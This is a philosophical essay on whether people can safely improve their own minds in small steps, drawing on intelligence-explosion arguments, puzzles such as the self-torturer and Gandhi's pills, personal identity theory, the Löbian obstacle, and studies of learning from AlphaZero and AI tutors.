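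Nobody knows how often improvement in small steps would get stuck at a local maximum. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, mentions the possibility that humans are at one, with no easy path to more intelligent systems, but doesn't find it very plausible in advance. He is right that it would be a strange coincidence if humans were as intelligent as any system could be, but it would be less strange if they were at a local maximum, because evolution stays at local maxima for a long time.

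### Ted Chiang and the missing first link

Even if brains are easier to alter than Yudkowsky fears, self-improvement could still run out soon, because making a mind better may not make it much better at improving minds. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued this in his 2021 *New Yorker* article "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". He was criticizing Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines without end. Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang thinks the idea gets less plausible the more one examines its assumptions.

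Good's argument assumes that a sufficiently intelligent being can make another being more intelligent than itself. Chiang objects that no known person, however clever, can raise another's intelligence by design. A great physicist can teach a student everything she knows, but the student has to understand it with the brain he already has. Doctors can prevent some harm, for instance by treating iodine deficiency in pregnancy, but this only lets a child reach the level she would have reached without the deficiency. If the cleverest people alive can't make an average person much cleverer, there is little reason to expect that someone slightly cleverer could make a genius, so the chain of improvements Good described seems unable to start.

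Chiang accepts that people can do far more than their ancestors could, and he attributes the improvement to shared cognitive tools. Ten-year-olds now do long divisions that would have given a Roman trouble, because they have better numerals, not better brains. One person invents a tool, millions use it, and some of them invent the next one. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply that mostly agrees with Chiang, reports his view that self-improvement happens "at the level of human civilization as a whole" rather than in individuals. In *The Earthling's secret weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2016) calls the same process cumulative culture. He gives the example of the internal combustion engine, which changed people's idea of distance.

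Some evidence from economics fits this picture. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes Michael Kremer's finding that over the past million years economies and populations grew faster as the number of people rose. Ord also discusses a model by Charles Jones in which ideas get harder to find as people use up the easier ones. In that model, a fixed number of equally able researchers can't keep technology growing at a steady percentage rate, so steady growth requires a growing population. If Jones is right, much of the progress of the last few centuries came from having more minds at work, and that progress is weak evidence of what would happen if one mind kept improving itself.

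In 2017, the software engineer François Chollet made a related argument that intelligence is always part of a larger system. He pointed to reports that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* similarly argues that the environment, rather than the brain, now limits human intelligence, and that self-improving systems in practice tend to improve at a steady rate or level off.

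In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky answers that human children have nearly always grown up among other humans, so evolution didn't select for a brain that could do without them. The fate of feral children therefore doesn't show that such a brain is impossible. He also cites the board game Go, which human masters learn from stronger players and many recorded games. In 2017, the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play far better than any human in three days, using only games against itself. A single system can therefore sometimes replace the knowledge a culture has accumulated. But Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so the program got immediate feedback on whether an idea had worked. A person who alters her own mind might wait years for that feedback.

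Chiang's point about design is less convincing than his point about tools. Until recently nobody could alter a living brain with any precision, so the failure of clever people to raise one another's intelligence mostly shows that they lacked the means. Similarly, no known person in 1800 could build a flying machine. His point about tools counts against only one version of the gradual path. If he is right, the woman would do better to wait for the next invention than to have the next treatment. She would also get no lead over anyone else, since everyone could use the invention.

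### The proportionality thesis

Good's argument requires cleverer beings to be better designers by a large enough margin. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers imagines a series of systems, each of which creates the next. He identifies the assumption that keeps the series going as the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each system can design a successor 10 per cent cleverer than itself, the series will eventually pass any level of intelligence.

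Chalmers suggests three ways the thesis could fail. There may be an upper limit to intelligence. Returns may diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain in one generation leads to 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Those gains would compound to only about 21 per cent, however many generations followed. Or intelligence may have little to do with the ability to design intelligent things. Yampolskiy quotes Toby Walsh's version of this last objection, that people confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at that task.

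Walsh's objection is a particular problem for human enhancement. The woman at the clinic doesn't design her own treatments, and a better memory wouldn't make her a pharmacologist. Her first treatment helps produce the second only if the clinic's researchers take it too and it makes them better at research. Chalmers allows for this by distinguishing capacities that can be used to increase themselves, as programming ability might be, from the capacities people care about. The second kind grows without limit only if it keeps rising with the first. He thinks this is more plausible for scientific ability than for the ability to be happy.

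Much of his essay is about machines, but he also considers enhanced brains, which might discover methods of enhancement that ordinary people couldn't. He expects them to be at best the first stage of an explosion, because living tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may also impose limits. He adds that people can't necessarily extend a method of producing intelligence to produce more of it. For example, biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but having better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies.

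In 2013 Yudkowsky used the phrase "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for the underlying question of how much ability a mind gains by using its ability to improve itself. In the MIRI reply he asks more generally how a mind's power grows with more resources and further improvement, and treats self-improvement as only part of the answer. Human evolution offers some support for optimism. Bostrom and Sandberg say that the human brain grew so rapidly that fairly simple genetic mechanisms must control its size, and the difference between what chimpanzees and humans can do is enormous. Returns evidently hadn't run out by the time evolution reached *Homo sapiens*. But the same change also brought language and culture, which may be a benefit a species gets only once.

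The pessimists mostly argue from the order in which people make discoveries. Yampolskiy expects a self-improving system to make the easy improvements first, after which further ones become rarer and less valuable. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) adds that a system has to acquire more hardware and data, which probably becomes harder as it grows more intelligent, though the paper concedes that its case isn't decisive. Medical research has a similar difficulty, because a brilliant researcher can design a better trial but still has to wait to see how the patients fare.

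*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) tries to prove the stronger claim that a machine can't design a more intelligent successor if it knows the successor's code and knows that the successor believes no mathematical falsehoods. The designer could use this knowledge to get at least as far in mathematics as the successor, so by the paper's measure the successor isn't more intelligent. The result concerns idealised machines with unlimited time, and the paper allows that designers who collaborate might escape it. It hardly applies to the woman, since no doctor has anything like the code of her brain. But it suggests that an improved mind might be completely understood only by someone who didn't need the improvement.

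### Gains of 10, 8 and 6.4

To illustrate the disagreement about returns, suppose the first step adds 10 units of ability and each later gain is *r* times the one before. The units are arbitrary and are not IQ points, which only rank people. If *r* is 0.8, the gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on. The total after *n* steps is 10 × (1 − *r*ⁿ) ÷ (1 − *r*), or 10*n* if *r* is 1.

| | After 2 steps | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | Eventual limit |
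|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.8 | 18 | 34 | 45 | 49 | 50 |
| *r* = 1 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | None |
| *r* = 1.1 | 21 | 61 | 159 | 573 | None |

With *r* at 0.8, someone could keep improving herself forever and her total gain would never reach 50 units. The first five steps would give her about two-thirds of that total. With *r* at 1.1, the twentieth step alone adds about 61 units, more than all the steps at 0.8 combined.

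The early steps are a poor guide to which series a person is in. After two steps the totals are 18, 20 and 21, and no existing test of mental ability could reliably distinguish such results in one patient. *r* could also be 1.1 while people made the easy changes and then fall to 0.5, in which case the good early results would be misleading.

Shrinking gains don't always imply a limit. If the gains were 10, then a half of 10, a third of 10, a quarter of 10 and so on, the total would eventually pass any number. But it would take 83 steps to pass 50 and more than 12,000 to pass 100, so a person would find it hard to tell such slow growth from a limit.

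The value of *r* also depends on the units. Suppose someone's ability goes from 10 to 20, then to 40, then to 80. Her gains double each time, so *r* is 2. A psychologist who measured the same ability by counting doublings would record a gain of one each time, and *r* would be 1. Chalmers acknowledges that for any scale on which the explosion argument works there will almost certainly be another on which it fails, and he asks for a scale that fits people's ordinary sense of what counts as far more intelligent. A claim that returns are diminishing doesn't mean much unless the person making it says what she is measuring, such as the number of problems of a given kind that someone can solve in a day.

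### How long each step takes

The series leaves out time, which matters because a human life is limited. Ord, writing about AI systems that help to build their successors, shows that the outcome depends heavily on how long each round of improvement takes. If every round takes the same time, ability can't become infinite by any particular date, no matter how fast the gains grow, because only finitely many rounds will have happened by then. It can do so only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. In a model that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings take only four years in total. Ord thinks that even AI is very unlikely to make its rounds arbitrarily short.

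People have much less room to shorten the time between steps. A treatment has to go through trials, the patient has to recover, and a gradualist insists that she live with the result before choosing again. If the woman takes her first step at 30 and another every five years until she is 75, she takes ten. By the table, she gains 45, 100 or 159 units. Even 159 units is nothing like an explosion, though it might be a very large change. Under Brennan's plan, with one step in each generation, the twentieth step would come nearly six centuries after the first. When steps are slow, a path with no limit may not take someone now alive much further than one that runs out, even though a series with *r* at 1.1 passes every level in the end.

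### Engelbart's better tools for making tools

Douglas Engelbart's laboratory tried to improve its own ability to improve by using its inventions to design better ones, a plan he called bootstrapping. In 1968 he demonstrated a system with a mouse, linked documents and a way for people in different places to work on the same text. It was years ahead of anything most programmers had seen. If better tools help people make still better tools, a team with some of the best in the world should have pulled further and further ahead of everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson later asked why this didn't happen.

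Part of the answer is probably that the tools helped with only some of the work. Suppose a fifth of the team's time went on tasks such as editing and finding documents, and each new generation of tools doubled the speed of those tasks. The first generation would cut the time for a project from 100 hours to 90, raising the team's output by 11 per cent. The second would cut it to 85 hours, for a further gain of 6 per cent, and the third would add only 3 per cent. These invented figures follow almost the same pattern as Chalmers's diminishing returns, even though the tools keep improving at a constant rate. Even if those tasks took no time, the team would still need 80 hours to work out what to build, make it work and persuade people to pay for it, so on these figures Engelbart's team could never have become more than 25 per cent more productive.

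The ceiling depends on how much of the work the tools can do. If they could do four-fifths of it, the limit would be a fivefold increase. If they could do all of it, there would be no ceiling of this kind, so AI systems that do AI research might behave differently from tools like the mouse. Engelbart's case is good evidence that a few excellent tools don't start a runaway process, but much weaker evidence about tools that can do most of their users' thinking. It is also only one case, and his laboratory may not have had the money or time for enough rounds of improvement to show what later ones would bring.

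Other companies adopted the laboratory's mouse and on-screen windows, and by the 1990s hundreds of millions of people could follow links between documents. Very few of them were trying to build better tools for thinking. The gain was large, as Chiang would expect, but everyone who used a computer shared it, including Engelbart's competitors.

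## Whether understanding each step adds up to understanding the whole change

Suppose self-improvement has no limit, and the woman at the clinic can keep taking treatments for as long as she likes. Suppose also that she understands each one beforehand and is glad of it afterwards. She still might not have understood and approved the whole change, just as someone can be comfortable with each of forty small loans without agreeing to go bankrupt.

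Knowledge of how the treatments work carries over from step to step better than other kinds of understanding. The clinic can write it down, and by the tenth treatment the woman can read the notes on the first nine with a better mind than she started with. She will also need to know how the treatments affect one another, which nobody can learn by studying them one at a time.

The ability to predict what she will think and do after one treatment carries over badly to predicting it after many. A weather forecaster can be right about tomorrow every day for a month without ever predicting the weather a month ahead. The woman's friends might likewise guess correctly, before each treatment, how she will behave after it, but have no idea before the first how she will behave after the tenth.

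It is easier to remember what an earlier stage of a change felt like than to imagine a later one. After the tenth treatment, a person may still remember what life was like after the fifth, but before the first she could perhaps imagine no further than the second. Each step was small enough for her to imagine beforehand, but she never imagined the whole change.

When someone improves her mind through a series of treatments, her judgment of whether the change is good can go wrong in two ways. Her values may shift as she goes, so that she approves the tenth treatment by standards she didn't have at the first. Even if her values never change, she can approve every step and still reject the overall result.

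### Ten million dollars and a dial

In 1990 the American philosopher Warren Quinn published *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, about a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. The dial goes from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the current rises so slightly from one setting to the next that he can't feel the difference. Each week he can leave the dial alone, or turn it up one setting and receive $10,000. He can never turn it down. Every week it seems reasonable to turn it up, since he will be richer and feel no worse. But at setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

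Each week starts with a free trial in which the man can compare different settings, so he can find out what any step will feel like and what the end will feel like. His tastes also stay the same. He still goes wrong, because he prefers each setting to the one before it, and a chain of such preferences can lead to a setting he likes much less than the one he started from.

Philosophers disagree about what his mistake is. The usual answer is that he should choose a sensible stopping point at the start, say 300, and keep to it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this explains the mistake only if he made a plan and broke it. A man who simply trusted himself to stop before the pain got too bad has no plan to break, but he has still obviously gone wrong when he reaches 1,000.

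Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman have a different answer, which White also discusses. They think the man has a vague goal, to live without too much pain, and that no single turn of the dial keeps him from achieving it. Similarly, no particular hour of typing is essential to writing a book, but someone who skips every hour won't finish. On this view, each of the man's choices might be blameless even though the whole series is irrational.

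White finds both answers incomplete. He proposes that the man should follow whatever plan would have been reasonable at the outset, whether or not he made it. The same advice would help the woman at the clinic. Before her tenth treatment, she should ask what limit would have been sensible before the first. The answer could give her a reason to refuse a gain that would be fine for someone making only one such choice.

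However, the man in Quinn's puzzle can work out a reasonable plan because he can try the settings in advance, while the woman can't try her tenth treatment before her first. The comparison also assumes that each step does some harm too small to notice. Each treatment might, for instance, make her very slightly less patient with her old friends. Quinn's puzzle shows that a series of sensible choices can end badly, but that is no reason to think that enhancement in particular will.

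### Gandhi's pills

The man with the dial at least knows at the end that something has gone wrong, but *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (Scott Alexander, 2012) describes a case in which nobody would. Gandhi refuses $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. Someone then offers him the same sum to take a pill that would make him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. This looks like a good bargain, because he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity. He decides to take five pills and then stop.

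But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is only 95 per cent as reluctant as the original. He cares slightly less about pacifism, so going down to 90 per cent seems fine to him. If every Gandhi is content to lose another five points, he will eventually take 100 pills, earn $100 million, and end up killing people in the streets of Delhi.

If a clinic asked its patients whether they were happy with the results, it would discover Quinn's kind of failure but miss Alexander's. The man in pain would complain, but Gandhi, once the pills had made him murderous, would probably recommend them. The clinic would learn more by asking people who haven't taken any pills.

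Gandhi's pill is unusually dangerous because it acts directly on the value that would lead him to refuse the next one. A memory treatment might affect someone's values only by accident, and these accidental changes could partly cancel out. If each of 25 treatments shifted the woman's values by the same small amount in a random direction, she would typically finish about five shifts from where she began, because the typical distance grows only with the square root of the number of shifts. If all 25 shifts were in the same direction, she would finish 25 shifts away. She should therefore worry most about changes in a consistent direction. A growing desire for further treatments would be one such change, and a clinic that earned money from returning patients might not try hard to prevent it.

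### Methuselah and the fading of connectedness

Even if the woman's values hardly change, she may end up with few links to the person who began. The philosopher David Lewis gave an extreme example in 1976. Methuselah lives for 969 years, as in the Bible, but his memories and character fade as new ones replace them. Suppose his mind at one age is closely related to his mind at another if the two ages are no more than 137 years apart, but not otherwise. Then Methuselah at 100 is closely related to Methuselah at 200, who is closely related to Methuselah at 300, but the first and the last are barely related.

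Lewis thought of a person as a series of momentary stages. According to the lecture notes *Survival and Identity*, he required every stage to be suitably related to every other, and the series to be as long as that condition allowed. The university handout *Lewis* (2001) explains that without the second requirement, someone's Tuesday stages would count as a separate person. Lewis accepted the theory's strange result that no single person lives through all 969 years. Instead, every 137-year stretch is a person, and a huge number of these people overlap.

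In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit distinguishes psychological connectedness from continuity. Connectedness consists of direct psychological links, and it can fade. Continuity is an overlapping chain of these links, and it holds as long as every link is strong enough. Methuselah at 969 is continuous with his boyhood self but hardly connected to him. A gradual path preserves continuity almost automatically, since each step is small. But it doesn't preserve connectedness, so on Parfit's view the woman has less and less reason to care about her later selves.

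Suppose that each treatment preserves 95 per cent of the woman's remaining connectedness to her original self. After *n* treatments, 0.95ⁿ of the original connectedness is left, which is about 49 per cent after 14 treatments and about 10 per cent after 45. These results depend heavily on the percentage that each treatment preserves.

| Connectedness kept at each step | Steps until less than half is left | Steps until less than a tenth is left |
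|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 230 |
| 95% | 14 | 45 |
| 90% | 7 | 22 |

Nobody knows the right figure, and no patient could tell 99 per cent from 95 per cent by introspection. But the calculation does show that people with very long lives have the most to worry about. If the woman has ten treatments between the ages of 30 and 75 and keeps 95 per cent at each, she ends up with about 60 per cent. If ordinary life also removes 2 per cent a year, she would keep only 40 per cent by 75 without the treatments, and 24 per cent with them. This is a substantial loss, but a person who lived for several centuries and kept taking steps would keep hardly anything.

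The assumption that losses compound is also open to question. Max More's *The Diachronic Self, chapter 4* (2014) points out that connectedness depends on how much of the earlier person survives in the later one, not on how much of the later person is new. Someone who learns Spanish loses nothing, and a treatment that only added abilities might not reduce connectedness at all. Other improvements do reduce it, since becoming serene means losing one's anger. More thinks an improvement reduces connectedness as much as a decline that changes the person to the same extent.

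More also thinks that values make up a large part of who someone is, and memories of past events a much smaller part. He expects that most people could become their ideal selves without becoming someone else, because a person's ideal self would still have the values she holds now. If 60 per cent of what makes the woman who she is were stable, and only the other 40 per cent faded at the rate above, she would still keep about 64 per cent after 45 treatments.

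This reply is strong if she chooses her ideal once and then moves towards it, but weaker for a gradual path on which she revises the ideal after each treatment. Gandhi at 95 per cent has a slightly less peaceful ideal than the original Gandhi did, and each later Gandhi can stay true to his own ideal even as that ideal becomes less peaceful at each step.

Some people may not mind losing touch with who they were. The philosopher Raymond Martin, whom More discusses, imagines an operation that gives people whatever physical and mental qualities they most want but erases more of their memories the more they change. Martin expects many people to accept it even if they would no longer be themselves afterwards. Someone who feels this way can ignore the table, but she would still have to worry about Gandhi's pills, because her idea of who she most wants to be could shift too.

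### Setting a limit in advance

Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to choose a limit before he takes the first pill and give himself a strong reason to stick to it. He could swear an oath to stop at five. If he doesn't trust himself to keep the oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill.

It helps if the limit is an obvious one. Alexander describes playing the game Civilization when he has work the next day. At midnight another ten minutes seems harmless, and at ten past it seems just as harmless. He does better if he decides early in the evening to stop at midnight, and then treats the choice as stopping then or playing all night. Midnight is what economists call a Schelling point, an option people settle on because it stands out. For the woman at the clinic, the top of the present human range would be a natural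 Schelling point. This is another argument for Agar's limit, and it holds even if going slightly past the limit would do nothing terrible.

The woman may later see no reason to respect the limit she chose. White describes Quinn's view that a reasonable plan still binds a person if, when she made it, she correctly anticipated everything that has happened since, including changes in her preferences. The man with the dial is still bound by his plan, because he learns nothing important along the way. But the woman will have learned what five treatments are like, which she couldn't have known when she chose the limit, so she may be free to reconsider. The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that abandoning a plan is irrational if one can foresee regretting it, but this doesn't restrain her if, like Gandhi, she expects to be perfectly happy afterwards.

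A limit therefore needs someone else to enforce it. A friend holding her possessions might be able to, but each treatment would make her better at persuading him to relent. It would be safer for the clinic to refuse further treatment. But the limit would stop her even if she was right to want another treatment, and the person who set it would have known less than the person it constrained.

### Reversing a step, and asking other people

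If the man with the dial could turn it down again by returning some of the money, he would have little to fear. He could turn it up until the pain bothered him, then go back to a setting he liked. Being able to reverse a change helps people who come to regret it, but it doesn't help Gandhi, who could take an antidote at any time and never wants one. Reversing a treatment may not restore the original person either. The woman would remember having been cleverer, and might have a career she could no longer manage.

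A treatment that wore off after a year would work better, because she would have her earlier mind back when she decided whether to renew it. But if only the tenth treatment wore off, she would still be deciding with a mind changed by the first nine. She would have to let all ten wear off to decide with a mind like her original one, and even then she would be ten years older. This approach suits a drug much better than new brain tissue, which nobody could remove every year without doing harm.

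She could also leave written instructions before the first treatment, listing what she never wanted to stop caring about. These would work well for clear cases, such as no longer wanting to see her children. They would be less useful for changes she hadn't thought of, and her later self would have to interpret them.

Unenhanced friends might not follow her reasoning now, but they could tell whether she was still kind and kept her promises. Their judgment would depend on how long they had known her. A lecture that Brewminate republished describes a Methuselah who becomes more self-absorbed over the centuries and is vicious and cruel by 500, although he never changes dramatically at any point. Friends who had met him at 400 might see nothing odd about him at 500, but anyone who had known him at 100 would be horrified. Reviewers should therefore compare her with the person who took the first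 treatment, and some of them should have known her then.

Reviewers who can forbid a treatment may forbid a good one because they don't understand it, but if they can only advise, a woman much cleverer than they are can easily dismiss their advice. It seems sensible to give them a veto over the early steps, when they can still follow what she is doing. Once they can no longer follow her, it is hard to say whether their veto would be a safeguard or just an obstacle.

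Brennan recommends pauses between steps and a standing right to stop. Pauses give slow side effects time to appear and novelty time to wear off, but they also give people time to get used to the change. After a few years, 95 per cent Gandhi would think of himself as Gandhi, and would compare the next pill's effects with how he was then. A pause is most useful if the person changing uses some of it to compare her current state with the one she started from, as the man with the dial could by turning it back to 0 during his weekly trial.

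### When the order of the steps matters

The woman would have to choose among treatments, and the order in which she took them might affect where she ended up. All these remedies, however, assume a single gradual path along which she can go too far.

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an ideal version of her would value, such as one who knew all the facts. He objects that there may be many such versions. A person's values may depend on the order in which she reads books and has experiences, even if she eventually gets to all of them. Much of ordinary life is like this. A man might meet a woman who loves the Stoics, move to another state with her, start reading Seneca, and come to hold opinions he would never have formed if he had met someone else.

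Suppose one treatment makes people more sympathetic and another makes them harder to upset. If the woman takes the first, she may refuse the second because it now seems callous. If she starts with the second, she may see no point in feeling other people's troubles more keenly. Either way she will be content, and each of her possible later selves might pity the other. Ten treatments can be taken in more than 3.6 million orders. Most of these may produce much the same result, but if they don't, her approval at the end shows only that she took the treatments in an order that led her to approve.

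Brainwashed people may also be glad they were changed, like the victims in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. Carlsmith suggests a test that doesn't depend on their approval, though he doesn't think it catches everything. If a persuader could have convinced people of anything, it counts for little that he convinced them of this particular thing. By the same reasoning, a treatment that made patients enthusiastic about whatever happened to them next would deserve suspicion.

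Carlsmith allows that different routes might converge. A clinic could test for convergence by giving volunteers the same treatments in different orders. If the volunteers all came to value similar things, that would be some evidence that their values didn't just reflect the route they took. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because they would also agree if one treatment on every route had corrupted them in the same way.

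### Trusting a mind one can't predict

Carlsmith also imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines, and can explain their appeal only by saying that they are a bit like happiness. Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies. He can't tell whether the being has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

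Vinge met a version of this problem when writing fiction. In the 1960s, after writing a story about a chimpanzee with boosted intelligence, he proposed one about the first boosted human. The editor John W. Campbell told him that nobody could write it. An author writing such a character is like the beginner at chess who can't predict the moves she will make after two years of lessons.

However, people can often predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. The same beginner can be almost certain that she would lose to a grandmaster, because she knows that he is trying to win and that he plays far better than she does. The woman at the clinic could have similar reasons to trust her later self. If her aims stayed the same and her abilities improved, she could expect her later self to achieve more of what she wants, in ways she hasn't thought of.

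Some of the later self's work would also be easy to check. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 times 97 is 8,051. A good record on problems with checkable answers would be a reason to trust the later self on other problems of the same kind. It would be a much weaker reason to trust her judgment on whether to leave her husband, because that answer can't be checked in the same way. And if her aims had changed, greater ability would make things worse. The beginner can predict that the grandmaster will get what he wants, but this doesn't reassure her, because he wants her to lose.

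AI researchers have studied a formal version of this problem, called the Löbian obstacle. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff consider a machine that takes an action only if it has proved, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. The machine is about to build a cleverer successor that will follow the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it can't predict them. So it has to prove in general that whenever these axioms prove an action safe, the action really is safe.

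A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents the machine from proving that its own axioms are reliable for every statement. Let X be any statement, such as "this action is safe". Löb showed that if axioms like the machine's can prove "if X can be proved from these axioms, then X is true", they can already prove X. The machine can therefore prove its axioms reliable only for statements it could already prove, where it doesn't need the assurance. If it could do so for every statement, it could also prove that 0 equals 1. It can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, but that successor would have to build a still weaker one, and over many generations the machines would be able to prove less and less. *Vingean Reflection* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, describes partial ways round the obstacle but no complete solution.

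The comparison with people is loose. The obstacle arises because the machine needs proof, whereas nobody needs proof before trusting her own future judgment. People know they will make some mistakes and plan accordingly, for instance by getting a second opinion. But the woman is worse off in another respect, because she can't inspect a design of her later self the way the machine can inspect its successor's before switching it on. The theory also generally assumes that the machine and its successor have the same goals, while even a proof that her later self would reason perfectly wouldn't show what that self would want.

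## Whether external aids increase their user's own understanding

Treatments that improve the mind may be a long way off, but people already adopt external tools for thinking. Someone can start using a spreadsheet or an AI assistant today and judge it next week with much the same mind as before. But if the tools keep getting more powerful, the user's judgment has to keep up with them. An aid that teaches its user something will help them choose the next one. If the aids only supply answers, the user could adopt ten of them and understand no more than before.

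### Otto's notebook

Some philosophers would say this puts the boundary of her mind in the wrong place. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes down anything important in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and sets off too. Most people would say Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They argue that if a process would count as thinking when it happened inside someone's head, it should also count when part of it happens outside.

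"The Extended Mind" counts Otto's notebook as part of his memory because he always has it with him, finds things in it easily, trusts what it says without checking, and wrote each entry because he had already accepted it. The paper doesn't claim the same for every book a person owns. A phone full of someone's own notes might pass all these tests. An AI assistant's answer to a new question fails the last one, since the user hadn't accepted the answer before she read it. Trusting it automatically would also often be a mistake.

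In the best-known objection, the philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that a tool can be closely connected to someone's thinking without being part of it, as a pencil helps a mathematician think but doesn't do any thinking. They are right about this, but Clark and Chalmers rely on the notebook's role as well as its connection to Otto. It is harder to settle whether the notebook really plays the same role as Inga's memory. If Inga hears that the museum has moved, she may realise at once that her plan to have lunch nearby won't work. Otto can cross out the old address, but the entry about lunch stays as it was until he happens to read it.

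This difference matters more for understanding than for memory. If Otto copies a proof of Pythagoras' theorem into his notebook, he may possess the proof in the way he possesses the address, but he doesn't understand it unless he can do things like explain why a step is needed or use the same idea on another problem. An AI assistant might do those things for him, and a determined defender of the extended mind could say that Otto and the assistant understand the theorem together. Erler and Müller accept that the extended mind is a possible challenge to their view that a calculator doesn't improve its user's abilities.

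Researchers usually avoid this dispute by testing what a person can still do without the aid. The test is a little unfair, because nobody would measure Inga's knowledge by removing part of her brain. But it is sensible for someone improving her mind in small steps, because she has to use the understanding she has without the aid to decide whether to trust it before she relies on it, and whether to replace it later.

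### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess gives some of the most encouraging evidence. An amateur can't analyze a position as Deep Blue does, but the best human players may be able to learn from a machine that plays better than they do. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human.

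The researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with inferior lines it had considered. They looked for patterns of activity in its neural network that distinguished the two, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. They then tested whether each concept could be taught by training a weaker version of the program on examples of it. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They dropped about a quarter of the rest because those concepts weren't consistently more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

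Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts without help.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. But each round had only 12 or 16 puzzles, and the fourth player solved just one more than before.

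The grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood AlphaZero's ideas rather than just copying its moves. In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to that square. After seeing this, the grandmaster explained how the advanced pawn would help White open up the opponent's position. The same player had solved none of the four puzzles for that concept beforehand, and solved two of four new ones afterward.

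The experiment has serious gaps, however. Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on ordinary puzzles, so some of the improvement may come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last round. They also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so a player could score better by learning to guess what AlphaZero would do. The teaching seems to have failed for at least one concept. A grandmaster found the right move before the lesson, but afterwards missed the right move in a new position.

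The result shows that the strongest human players could learn some ideas from a superhuman player, though they were already closer to the machine's level than everyone else. It does not establish Deutsch's view that people can understand anything explicable. The researchers selected the concepts partly because a weaker artificial player could learn them from examples, and nobody knows how much of what they discarded a human could learn.

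A larger study of Go suggests the same. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to estimate how good each one was. The quality of play changed little for decades, then rose after 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before, and these tended to be good. Professionals don't use programs during tournaments, so their unaided play had improved. Some of the gain may come from memorised openings, though, and because all professionals gained access to strong programs at about the same time, there is no similar group without access to compare them with.

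### Trials in which students lost the aid

Grandmasters know their subject extremely well and want to get better at it, whereas most people who use an AI assistant are trying to finish a task. Trials with ordinary learners have given much less consistent results.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to AI during one short study session modestly improved students' later performance without it. They gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Supervisors made sure that only one group used AI tools. Everyone then took a five-question test without AI. The group that had had access to AI scored about 63.5 per cent and the others 56.3 per cent, a difference of about a third of a question per student. On another test a week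 later, the gap was 3.9 percentage points. The AI group also wrote somewhat better essays that week, again without AI.

Students in the experiment also guessed how much AI had helped or would have helped them. Those who had used it guessed close to the measured effect, while those who had not used it overestimated the effect. This slightly supports the gradualist view that people judge a step better after taking it.

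Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a trial among secondary-school pupils in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a second used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of full solutions, and a third practised without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that, among the roughly 1,000 pupils, those with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than those without AI, but 17 per cent worse on the exam that followed, when nobody had AI. Those given hints did 127 per cent better in practice and showed no clear loss on the exam.

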